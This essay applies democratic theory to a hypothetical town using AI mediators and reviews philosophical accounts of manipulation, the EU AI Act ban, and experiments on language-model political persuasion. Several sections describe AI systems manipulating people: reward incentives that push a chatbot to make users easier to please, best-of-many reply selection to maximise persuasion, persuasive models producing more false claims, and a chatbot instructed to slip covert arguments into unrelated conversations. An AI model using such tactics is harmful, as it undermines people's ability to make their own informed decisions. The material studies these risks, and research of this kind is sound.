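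A group that requires shared reasons may be unable to adopt a goal that all its members support. In one of List's examples, every member of a legislature wants to protect a natural habitat, but for different reasons, and a majority rejects each proposed reason. The town could be in the same position if a third of residents want retreat for safety, a third for the sake of the marsh and a third to save money. If an AI mediator includes a reason for retreating in each statement it drafts, every draft may fail even though all the residents want to retreat.

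Since real towns almost never reach full agreement, someone also has to judge what people *could* agree to. Habermas allowed participants to speak for absent people by imagining their point of view, and critics reply that this leaves little difference between real and imagined dialogue. With a system that predicts which plan everyone would accept, a town could go further and skip the discussion altogether. Habermas wanted actual people to test norms by discussing them, so he would have had reason to treat the prediction only as a proposal. Residents would also need to be able to dispute the system's forecasts, reword its questions and add their own options, as would people outside the town whom the plan affects, such as those in the villages that would take the new houses. Commentators disagree about whether the Habermas Machine, named after him, fits his theory.

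Baynes also writes that, in Habermas's model, reasons should travel from public discussion into the institutions that make decisions, not the reverse. A council that uses a chatbot to persuade residents to accept a plan it has already adopted reverses this direction, even if the chatbot is courteous.

### Pettit and the power to contest

Pettit begins with domination, which means living under someone else's unchecked power to interfere in one's life. A kind master who never interferes can still dominate people, because they depend on that kindness. A government avoids dominating its citizens when they can effectively contest what it does. They need to know its reasons, because a decision is hard to challenge without them.

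This standard is demanding for AI systems. A system could be accurate and built with good intentions and still leave residents dominated if nobody could challenge how it summarised their views. Residents would need to be able to see what it did with their contributions, correct its mistakes and appeal to someone who could overrule it, so publishing a description of the software would not be enough.

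The need for reasons is also a common argument for the premise-based procedure. If a town declares that it cannot hold the shore and can find new homes, but then rejects retreat, it has no coherent answer for a family that asks why it is paying for another wall. In the table above, coherence would require the town to retreat, but two of the three residents oppose this. They may well answer that they would rather live in an inconsistent town than leave their homes for the sake of consistency. This seems to me the hardest objection to Pettit's approach, because a standard meant to protect people from a power they do not control can commit them to a goal that most of them reject.

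The premise-based procedure also gives power to whoever writes the list of conditions. If the system adds a third condition, that the town can afford the move, and two of the three residents reject it, the result switches from retreat to defence even though no one has changed their mind.

### Estlund, Landemore and the quality of decisions

If only fairness mattered, the town could decide the future of the seafront by tossing a coin. Estlund observes that nothing could be fairer between people who prefer different options, yet hardly anyone would accept this method. He concludes that people expect a democratic procedure to be better than chance at finding good decisions. A critic can reply that voting differs from a coin toss because it tends to select what most people think best. Estlund answers that fairness alone gives no reason to favour the more popular option, so the critic is relying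 on some further value.

In David Estlund's account, epistemic proceduralism, a decision is legitimate if it comes from a fair procedure that is better than random at reaching correct decisions and better than any available alternative. Both comparisons must be made on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept. Unlike Rousseau, Estlund allows that a legitimate decision may be wrong. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has even more confidence in collective judgment. She argues that large, inclusive groups tend to decide well because their members approach problems differently and catch each other's mistakes.

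These accounts offer a way to choose between the two results in the table, at least where the conditions are matters of fact. List works through a case in which each person has a 65 per cent chance of judging each condition correctly. If both conditions are true, the chance that a given resident recognises both is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42 per cent. A town of 20,000 would then almost certainly vote against retreat when retreat was right, but if it voted on each condition separately, it would almost certainly get both right.

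In other cases, a direct vote on safety would do better than separate votes on each danger. Residents may be able to tell that the seafront is unsafe but disagree about whether the danger comes from storms, erosion or groundwater. Separate votes could then reject all three. A system designed for good decisions would therefore need evidence about what residents can judge well. On Landemore's view, it would also need to preserve the differences in how they think, which a single standard briefing could reduce.

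Goal revision poses a particular problem for these accounts. Engineers can eventually check a forecast of erosion, but there is no comparable way to check whether keeping neighbours together matters more than keeping houses. As in Elsa's case, neither the old values nor the new ones can settle the question.

If quality matters, someone will also ask why the town should not let the best judge decide, which may one day be a machine. Estlund rejects rule by those who know best, even if such people exist. He argues that citizens need not accept an important moral judgment just because they expect "this person or that thing" to be reliable. Cristina Lafont raises a related objection to citizens' assemblies whose conclusions everyone else must take on trust. Residents can reasonably rely on a machine's tide forecasts and still refuse to accept its judgment about what their town is for.

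### Riker's challenge

The American political scientist William Riker thought it was a mistake to search for the people's will. Dowding (2006) reconstructs Riker's argument in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, starting from a voting cycle. Suppose the town has accepted retreat and must choose between rehousing everyone together, getting each household the best price, and restoring the marsh. The residents form three equal groups.

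| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Together | Price | Marsh |
| Group 2 | Price | Marsh | Together |
| Group 3 | Marsh | Together | Price |

A town is choosing among three goals, labelled "together", "price" and "marsh". Two thirds of residents prefer "together" to "price", two thirds prefer "price" to "marsh", and two thirds prefer "marsh" to "together". If the town votes on two of the goals and then pits the winner against the third, the third always wins. Software that sets the order of the votes would therefore determine the goal.

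Riker generalised from such cases using a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no method of ranking three or more options can satisfy a few mild conditions for every possible set of preferences. Different methods can produce different winners from the same preferences, and nobody can check which is the true one without using yet another method. Riker added that politicians can manipulate results by controlling the agenda or voting strategically, often without anyone being able to tell. He concluded that votes do not reveal a popular will and that the point of elections is to let people remove their rulers.

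The example of the three residents in the earlier table supports part of this. No further fact about their opinions makes either retreat or defence the town's real goal. But if Resident 2 came to believe that the town could find new homes, both procedures would yield retreat. The popular will is indeterminate in some cases and fairly clear in others, so how widely Riker's conclusion applies depends on how common the indeterminate cases are.

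Mackie, in *Democracy Defended* (2003), argues that cycles and manipulation are too rare or too harmless to matter. Ingham is less reassured, because much of the evidence concerns choices among a few fixed options. Cycles are much harder to avoid when options vary in several ways at once, as they do when a town decides how many streets to give up, how fast, and how to divide the money. Some theorists hope that deliberation will align people's preferences and remove the cycles. An experiment by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues found more alignment after deliberation, but in a group that had no cycle beforehand. Ingham remarks that deliberation should be tested as a remedy in groups that do have cycles.

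### What distortion can mean without a prior will

If Riker is right, residents cannot complain that an AI system distorted the town's will, because the town had no will before anyone asked. They can still object if a summary wrongly records Resident 2 as believing in the new homes, since Riker's argument grants that individuals have coherent preferences. They can also object if the town agreed to vote directly on retreat but the system inferred the result from the conditions, or if the council ran both procedures in private and published the result it preferred. Residents can make each of these objections without knowing what the town really wanted.

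People can judge a procedure by whether it treats them as equals, whether its workings are public, and whether they can challenge it. Dowding notes that if there is no independent measure of the popular will, people can choose between ways of voting only by other criteria. To treat residents as equals, a procedure must give them the same weight in the count and the same chance to propose options. For its workings to be public, residents must know the questions, their order and the counting rule before they vote. A system that finds a conflict like the one in the first table would also have to report both results, so that residents can decide openly which should count.

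Openness to challenge takes more than a formal right to say no. Ingham illustrates this with an imaginary country where voters can remove any official, but every candidate belongs to the same privileged class and favours the same policies, so the voters' veto changes nothing. Residents who can reject any draft an AI mediator offers are in much the same position if every draft assumes retreat. They also need to be able to put their own text to the vote.

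These criteria do not fully answer Estlund, since a town could meet them by tossing a coin in public, with equal chances for each side and a right of appeal. They rule out some procedures but do not identify a single best one. They support giving the families on the lowest street a real opportunity to reopen the question before the wall comes down, but not a veto over the majority.

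## Persuasion and manipulation

A town can adopt a goal because somebody manipulated the voters, even if it counts votes fairly, publishes its rules and lets anyone propose an option. Persuasion changes a person's mind through reasons or information that the person can assess, whereas manipulation exploits or bypasses the person's judgement. Designers need to know what to look for if they want to keep manipulation out of an AI system, but philosophers disagree about what it means to exploit or bypass someone's judgement.

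The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that someone might try when giving reasons has failed, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging and making a person doubt their own judgement. Most people would call most of these manipulation, so a good definition should cover them but not honest argument or outright force.

### What makes an influence manipulative

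Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence, which the target is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. Manipulators often exploit a particular person's weaknesses too, but on this view that only makes the influence more effective. A council would manipulate residents if its chatbot secretly waited until they were anxious to bring up floods. The definition explains why people who discover such a scheme feel like puppets, since they had thought they were acting for their own reasons.

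However, people usually notice when someone nags them or tries to make them feel guilty. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) adds the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers may notice the trick and still be swayed by it. Susser and his co-authors reply that people who see an influence can weigh it like anything else. If they give in, either they could not resist, which makes it coercion, or they acted on a bad reason. But Klenk also points out that if manipulation ends when the target notices it, as their definition implies, the easy remedy is to tell residents to be more vigilant, when it would be better to restrain the manipulator.

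Others define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal messages, at least as films portray them, but hardly any of the ten tactics, because a person being guilt-tripped still deliberates. If bypassing reason means using anything other than rational argument, the definition covers too much, including graphic warnings about smoking and smart clothes at a job interview. Counting some emotional appeals as rational would help, but would require a way to tell which ones, which the definition was supposed to provide.

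In his 1996 account, Robert Noggle describes manipulation as trickery. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Manipulators, in Noggle's view, try to make someone's mental states fall short of these standards. Philosophers disagree about whose view of the standards counts. If a campaigner sincerely believes a false forecast and frightens people with it, Noggle would not call this manipulation, but philosophers who apply an objective standard might.

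Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out nagging and emotional blackmail, which can work without any false belief. Some philosophers therefore describe manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, as when a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. Most of them think only some manipulation takes this form, so it is natural to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This combined definition covers more cases but does not explain what they have in common. Klenk adds that it is awkward for designers, because a disclaimer may remove a hidden influence but do nothing about pressure.

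Klenk proposes that manipulators are indifferent to reasons. They want to produce some effect, and they don't choose their method in order to reveal reasons to the other person. They need not want to deceive anyone. For example, a web designer may let software test several versions of a page and keep the one that sells the most. If that page makes it hard to cancel a subscription, the designer didn't plan to trap customers but also didn't care how the page increased sales. Klenk suggests that the same test can be applied to a system without intentions by asking what function its method of influence serves.

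| | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason (literally) | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaigner openly nags a neighbour to sign a petition | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, if only the signature matters |
| The council knowingly publishes a false flood map | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Software selects a misleading page that nobody meant to mislead | No | No | No | No | Yes |

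The indifference definition fits software best, but it may cover too much. Klenk acknowledges that all generative AI systems might count as manipulative under it. Oddly, so would a campaigner who publishes an accurate table of costs only because tests showed that tables win votes. Residents receive a good reason that they can check, so they have little to complain about, however cynical the campaigner is. Klenk's definition is therefore more useful for judging the influencer than for judging whether the residents' decision was their own.

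Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may be justified, although it would have been better to find an honest way to help. A council might likewise be justified in guilt-tripping a stubborn resident into leaving home on the night of a storm. It would have a much weaker excuse during a years-long debate about retreat, because it has time to give reasons.

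### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, consider systems that manipulate people although no designer wanted them to. They do not propose a single definition. Instead, they describe four axes on which definitions can differ:

- Incentive: whether influencing people would increase the reward that the system receives in training.
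- Intent: whether the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve some objective.
- Covertness: how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: how far the influence leaves people worse off.

Incentives are the easiest to write down. Let $s_t$ be a resident's state of mind at time $t$, $a_t$ what the system shows them, and $r_t$ the reward it then receives. If the system learns to maximise the sum of its rewards, and what it shows today affects the resident's state tomorrow, there is a path

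$$a_t \rightarrow s_{t+1} \rightarrow r_{t+1}$$

from its action to its reward through the resident's mind. For instance, a chatbot that earns reward from high ratings has an incentive to make residents easier to please. It may never act on this incentive, because it may have had too little training to find a way. A model can also pick up manipulative tactics by imitating the novels and web pages in its training data.

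Intent is much harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner under which, roughly, an agent intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected the action to serve its goals at least as well as any alternative. Suppose a chatbot tells a frightened resident about a family who drowned. To apply the definition, an investigator would need to know what the chatbot expected the story to achieve and how much it valued that result, but a language model contains no readable list of either. The chatbot could have written the same words because similar conversations in its training data contained such stories, because post-training rewarded vivid answers, or because it had worked out that fear would change the resident's vote.

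An investigator could instead change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts. If the chatbot switches to guilt when the story stops working, that makes it more plausible that it was pursuing an effect. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This is further evidence, though the written reasoning may leave out what produced the answer.

Dropping the requirement of intent also has a drawback, since a system that tries out responses at random could then count as manipulative because of a single accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the compromise of calling a system manipulative if its designer did not take enough care to prevent manipulation. This would suit the town well, because residents can question a council about its precautions without first settling what goes on inside a model.

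Covertness and harm are hard to measure. Asking residents whether they noticed a tactic may prompt them to say yes. To measure harm, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the chatbot, which is not obvious. Residents might have read the local newspaper, used a different chatbot or ignored the issue. Measuring harm is harder still when the town is revising its goals, because people who value their houses and people who value staying together will disagree about whether retreat is a harm.

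### The European Union's ban

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation without settling these disputes. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The text of the law, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, contains five elements:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
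2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The objective or the effect is to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to them or to other people, or is reasonably likely to do so.

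The ban applies only if all of these elements are present. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* groups them into four conditions and notes that the official guidelines also require a plausible causal link.

The EU AI Act covers manipulation that people notice but cannot resist, as well as hidden influence, according to *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the Act. The recital also states that the harm need not be intended and can accumulate over time. Lawful medical treatment is exempt, and ordinary lawful advertising does not in itself count as harmful manipulation. In its *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the European Commission expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation. These guidelines are not binding, and authorities have to assess each case separately.

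The requirement of significant harm leaves a large gap. Suppose the council's chatbot deceives residents into voting for retreat, but the council pays them generously and they all end up safe and comfortable. They have lost control of a decision about their town, yet they have suffered none of the physical, psychological, financial or economic harms that the law firm Freshfields lists in its summary. The recital's list of harms is not exhaustive, so a regulator could try to count the loss of self-government as a harm, but the text gives little support for this.

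It may also be impossible to prove that the system changed a decision. If it changed 400 votes out of 20,000, probably nobody could tell which 400. The law mentions groups, which may help, but someone would still have to show what the group would otherwise have decided. The word "purposefully" makes it unclear whether the law covers tactics that a system learned without anyone choosing them. A campaign that deceives residents without using AI falls under other laws.

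### Four hard cases

Suppose the chatbot tells residents that the sea wall has cracked twice, that repairs cost more each year and that other towns have retreated safely. All of this is true, but the chatbot doesn't mention that the compensation will not buy a similar house nearby. In a comparable example from Carroll and colleagues, someone tries to keep a person off a plane by telling them about recent crashes. This is trickery if whoever chose the facts knew the selection was misleading. The influence is hidden if the council describes the chatbot as a neutral adviser, because residents are not warned that it takes a side. A leaflet headed "Vote for retreat" could contain the same facts without hiding its influence, because readers expect it to take a side and can look for what it leaves out.

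Every summary leaves something out, but that does not excuse the council if it leaves things out in order to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He cannot avoid bumping into other passengers, but this does not entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

Overwhelming someone with claims is harder to classify. Suppose a resident objects to retreat and the chatbot responds with forty claims about tides, insurance and house prices in ten minutes. The chatbot hides nothing and may say nothing false, but the resident cannot assess that many claims in that time, so this is not persuasion in the sense defined above. It could be trickery, if the number of claims makes the case look stronger than it is, or pressure, if it wears the resident down. One useful check, which Klenk suggests for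 detecting indifference, is to compare what the system produced with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A system with that aim would probably have given the five most important claims and the best objection to each.

A long engineering report also contains more claims than most residents can check, and nobody would call it manipulative for that reason. Klenk notes that believing testimony from a credible source is not normally a sign of manipulation. But because the report is public, other engineers can take a month to look for mistakes, which they can't do with a private conversation.

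Emotional appeals are easier to defend when a real resident tells her own story. A woman describes carrying her father upstairs in the dark as water filled the kitchen, and several listeners change their minds about retreat. If manipulation means bypassing reason, and every emotional appeal bypasses reason, then her speech is manipulative, which is a good argument against that definition. On Noggle's account, it depends on whether the fear suits the danger. It does for her neighbours on the lowest street, but perhaps not for listeners who live on the hill and come away afraid for their own houses. Dowding's conditions for honest persuasion would also allow her speech, since they rule out appeals to emotions the speaker does not share. A chatbot that invented a similar story in the first person would have great difficulty meeting that condition.

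An AI system might choose one person's story over two hundred others because it frightens a particular reader the most. She has manipulated no one, and the system has not changed her words, but its choice is manipulative on Klenk's account. It is probably manipulative on Susser's account too if readers do not know about it.

Finally, the system has to show residents' statements in some order, and that order can influence people without their noticing. Some evidence suggests a similar effect in medicine, where patients accept an operation more readily when told of a 90 per cent survival rate than of a 10 per cent death rate. On the hidden-influence account, an engineer who lists the statements alphabetically without thinking about it is not manipulating anyone, because no one intends the effect. If the council learns that the order favours retreat and keeps it for that reason, the same list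 becomes manipulative. The best remedy is to give each resident a different random order, so that the effects roughly cancel out across the town, though each person is still influenced.

### What scale adds

Influences do not cancel out when they all come from one source. Suppose each resident estimates how many years the wall will last, and that their errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and average zero. If the correlation between any two residents' errors is $\rho$, the variance of the average error among $n$ residents is

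$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho}{n} + \rho\right).$$

If $\sigma$ is ten years and the errors are independent, the average estimate of 20,000 residents will typically be wrong by less than a month. If the correlation between errors is only 0.1, the average will typically be wrong by about three years, which is no better than the average of ten independent estimates. Adding more residents barely helps, because the term $\rho$ does not shrink as $n$ grows.

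An accurate shared source can still be useful. Residents who all consult a good forecast may make much smaller errors than they would alone, and if they have read the same local newspaper for years, their judgments were never independent. But when the shared source is wrong, fewer people can notice. This is more serious for questions of value, because no later measurement can expose the mistake.

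Scale also affects which side wins. If 100 canvassers each talk to 200 residents and win over ten of them, and each canvasser is equally likely to support either side, most of their efforts cancel out, and the net gain for one side is typically about 100 people. A single system that talks to all 20,000 residents and persuades them at the same rate, 5 per cent, gains 1,000 people for the side it favours, even if none of its conversations is more manipulative than a canvasser's.

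Opponents could restore the balance with a system that had the same reach, but a residents' group may have only leaflets and public meetings. They may also not know which arguments they need to answer. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who warns that companies that tailor their messages may produce too many versions to monitor or to recover later. A council chatbot that gives each household a different argument could create the same problem.

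Newspapers, parties and schools have always shaped people's preferences at scale, so a large audience does not by itself make influence illegitimate. But people usually tolerate these institutions when their influence is visible and others can challenge it. Rival newspapers can read and attack each other's articles. Parties campaign against each other under their own names. Schools have a captive audience, but parents can read the curriculum and argue about it, and children hear other opinions at home. People do object to a newspaper when these conditions fail, as in a town whose only newspaper belongs to the company that wants to build on the seafront.

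So the comparison doesn't justify exempting AI systems, but it also counts against treating them as uniquely dangerous. A chatbot that presents the best case for each option might expose residents to more disagreement than their newspaper did. Several competing chatbots would be better still, if they did not all learn the same mistakes from the same data. If the council offers only one, it could at least publish the chatbot's instructions, let opponents write the case against retreat, and keep a record of the chatbot's arguments, with residents' names removed, so that others can answer them.

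## How far language models move political opinions

In the comparison between canvassers and a chatbot, both were assumed to win over 5 per cent of the residents they talked to. Experiments suggest that the real figure depends mostly on whether people have come to discuss the topic. One conversation in which a model openly argues for a policy can raise support for it by about 20 percentage points. When a model has to slip its arguments into conversations about other things, the gain may be 1 percentage point or nothing.

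In most of these experiments, researchers ask people how far they agree with a policy, have a language model try to change their minds in a conversation, and then ask again. A control group doesn't have this conversation, so the difference between the groups measures the model's effect. Researchers report this effect in different units. Some give the average shift in points on a scale from 0 to 100, where a shift of 10 points does not mean that 10 per cent of people changed sides. Others count how many more people support the policy. Still others divide the average shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely opinions vary in the sample, so that they can compare questions with different scales.

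### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. They could leave after two exchanges but stayed, on average, for seven exchanges and nine minutes. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so current ones may be more persuasive.

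A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points out of 100, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message by the same model. Larger models were also more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training computation adding about 1.6 points. But post-training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

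The researchers then tried to make models more persuasive. Training a model to imitate the most successful earlier conversations made no reliable difference. A second method used a separate model, trained on 56,283 conversations, to predict how far a reply would change the other person's mind. At each turn the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. Open-source models moved opinions by 7.3 points without this method and by 2.3 points more with it, but the gain was much smaller for models that their developers had already post-trained heavily. The method also made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Overall, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent.

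The researchers also compared instructions to the model to use eight different strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's own moral values. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's values did worse than the bare instruction.

Personalisation, which many people fear most, moved opinions only 0.4 points further on average and never more than 1 point, even when the model had a person's age, politics and reasons for their view. Banning a council's chatbot from using personal data would therefore make it only slightly less persuasive. Residents would still receive different arguments from one another, because the model writes new text for each conversation.

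Hackenburg and colleagues think that information explains much of this pattern. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation between the conditions they tested. But telling a model to provide information does not always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction on newer models in experiments with 19,145 people. The instruction made several models slightly more persuasive, but it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 to 13 percentage points.

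### Persuasion and accuracy

A persuader that relies on information could leave people better informed if the information is true. In the *Science* experiments, a model with web access checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

The most persuasive settings produced less accurate claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. That version was also more persuasive than its predecessor but about 13 percentage points less accurate. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, prompt, post-training and personalisation would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent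 in the average condition.

The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. It seems more likely that a model pushed to produce many claims gets more of them wrong. This resembles Klenk's indifference to reasons more than deliberate trickery, so a council could mislead residents just by asking for the most convincing chatbot available.

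Residents might not notice false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. Their answers had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt they learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

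### Models against skilled people

The same researchers compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. As an incentive, the best of the humans could win £1,000. They included members of the public, the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare.

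| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points out of 100) | Further shift achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved slightly, though perhaps by chance, and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

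The coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it no longer outperformed the debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The earlier example of a chatbot that gives a resident forty claims in ten minutes was therefore realistic, although these conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

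A council could easily cap the length and speed of a model's replies, and residents could easily check that the cap was followed. Even with the cap, the model would be as persuasive as a coached champion debater. However, the experiments covered only text conversations between strangers, and a neighbour at the door may have advantages over a debater typing to a stranger.

Chen and colleagues compared conversations with language models to campaign advertisements. Conversations raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by 20 percentage points, while a video advertisement raised it by 14. Conversations raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 14 points, compared with an estimated 6 for an advertisement in an earlier experiment. The advertisements lasted at most a minute, while the conversations typically ran to seven turns, so the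 extra time people spent may explain part of the difference.

Most of the effect fades within months. In the *Science* experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Five to ten months after the experiment with debaters, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A conversation with a model could therefore matter a good deal in a vote held a week later but very little in one held a year later, unless people keep having such conversations.

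### From opinions to signatures

A town adopts a goal through actions such as voting, signing petitions and attending meetings. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with language models would lead 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

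The approaches that changed opinions the most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion of a petition, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The most effective strategy for getting signatures combined all the techniques, including emotional appeals and getting people to plan when they would act.

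Changes of opinion occurred mainly among people who did not already support a petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A system could therefore mobilise the supporters of one side and change which goal a town adopts without changing anyone's mind. Opinion surveys before and after the campaign would not reveal this. Most definitions of manipulation would not cover it either, since reminding people to act on their own views is usually harmless, but the residents could still complain that the council's system reminded only one side.

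### Warnings and suspicion of bias

Warnings reduce a persuasive model's effect but do not remove it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short notice on 3,208 Americans explaining that language models can have motives other than accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they may present information selectively. In one experiment the topic was whether to allow denser housing, and in the other it was one of 15 political questions.

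The warning cut the change in people's views by 48 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Adding a disclosure of which side the model would take made no detectable difference. Participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly, so the warning seems to have made them more careful in that conversation without making them more wary of AI in general.

A language model that argues honestly also persuades people less when they suspect it of political bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that every job an immigrant takes is one job fewer for a citizen. They told the model to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, some participants read that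 the model's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who had not read this message, and by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, among those who had. The share who abandoned the belief completely was 34 per cent without the message and 22 per cent with it. Participants who had read the message stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more.

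A milder message, that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts, had no detectable effect. This is surprising, given how well Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked. The results may differ because their warning mentioned deliberate persuasion, while the milder message described an accidental flaw. The two experiments also used different topics and models, so only a direct comparison could show why the results differed.

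A council that uses a chatbot should probably warn residents that it can be persuasive, since the warning is easy to give and appears to protect them. But opponents of a plan could use similar warnings to discredit an accurate chatbot by linking it to a political party. Residents who dismiss a correct flood forecast because of the company that built the chatbot are not judging the plan more independently.

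### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, people agreed to talk about a topic that the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when they don't. They built a chatbot similar to the commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when the participants had got used to it, the researchers divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

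- 1,422 people used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions.
- 1,106 people used an ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The covert instructions limited the chatbot to raising basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the conversation was already about something related, such as jobs, taxes or automation. It argued for the policy with opponents and against it with supporters. The researchers chose basic income because many everyday topics lead to it and few Americans have firm views on it. They paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

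The chatbot still had few opportunities to discuss basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60 per cent of the covert group had encountered basic income at least once, and the chatbot had mentioned it in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

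| | Covert persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95 per cent interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95 per cent interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect on the overall index is barely distinguishable from zero, and the effect on the hypothetical vote is indistinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

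The models themselves were capable persuaders. In an earlier test, one open conversation about basic income with either of them moved opinions by 0.56 or 0.82 standard deviations. The small effect must therefore have another cause, and scarce exposure is only part of it. If the chatbot influenced only people who heard its argument, then

$$\text{average effect} = \text{share reached} \times \text{effect on those reached}.$$

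People assigned to the covert group were 51 percentage points more likely to hear the chatbot argue its side. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who heard it argue because of their assignment, which is only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many of its arguments as people who gave it few, but they were no more persuaded.

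A passing remark is a much weaker attempt at persuasion than a discussion. In the covert conversations, the sentences that named basic income totalled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open ones. Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas a covert remark might have come weeks before the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the *Science* experiments, it would be about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations after a month, still roughly four times the covert effect.

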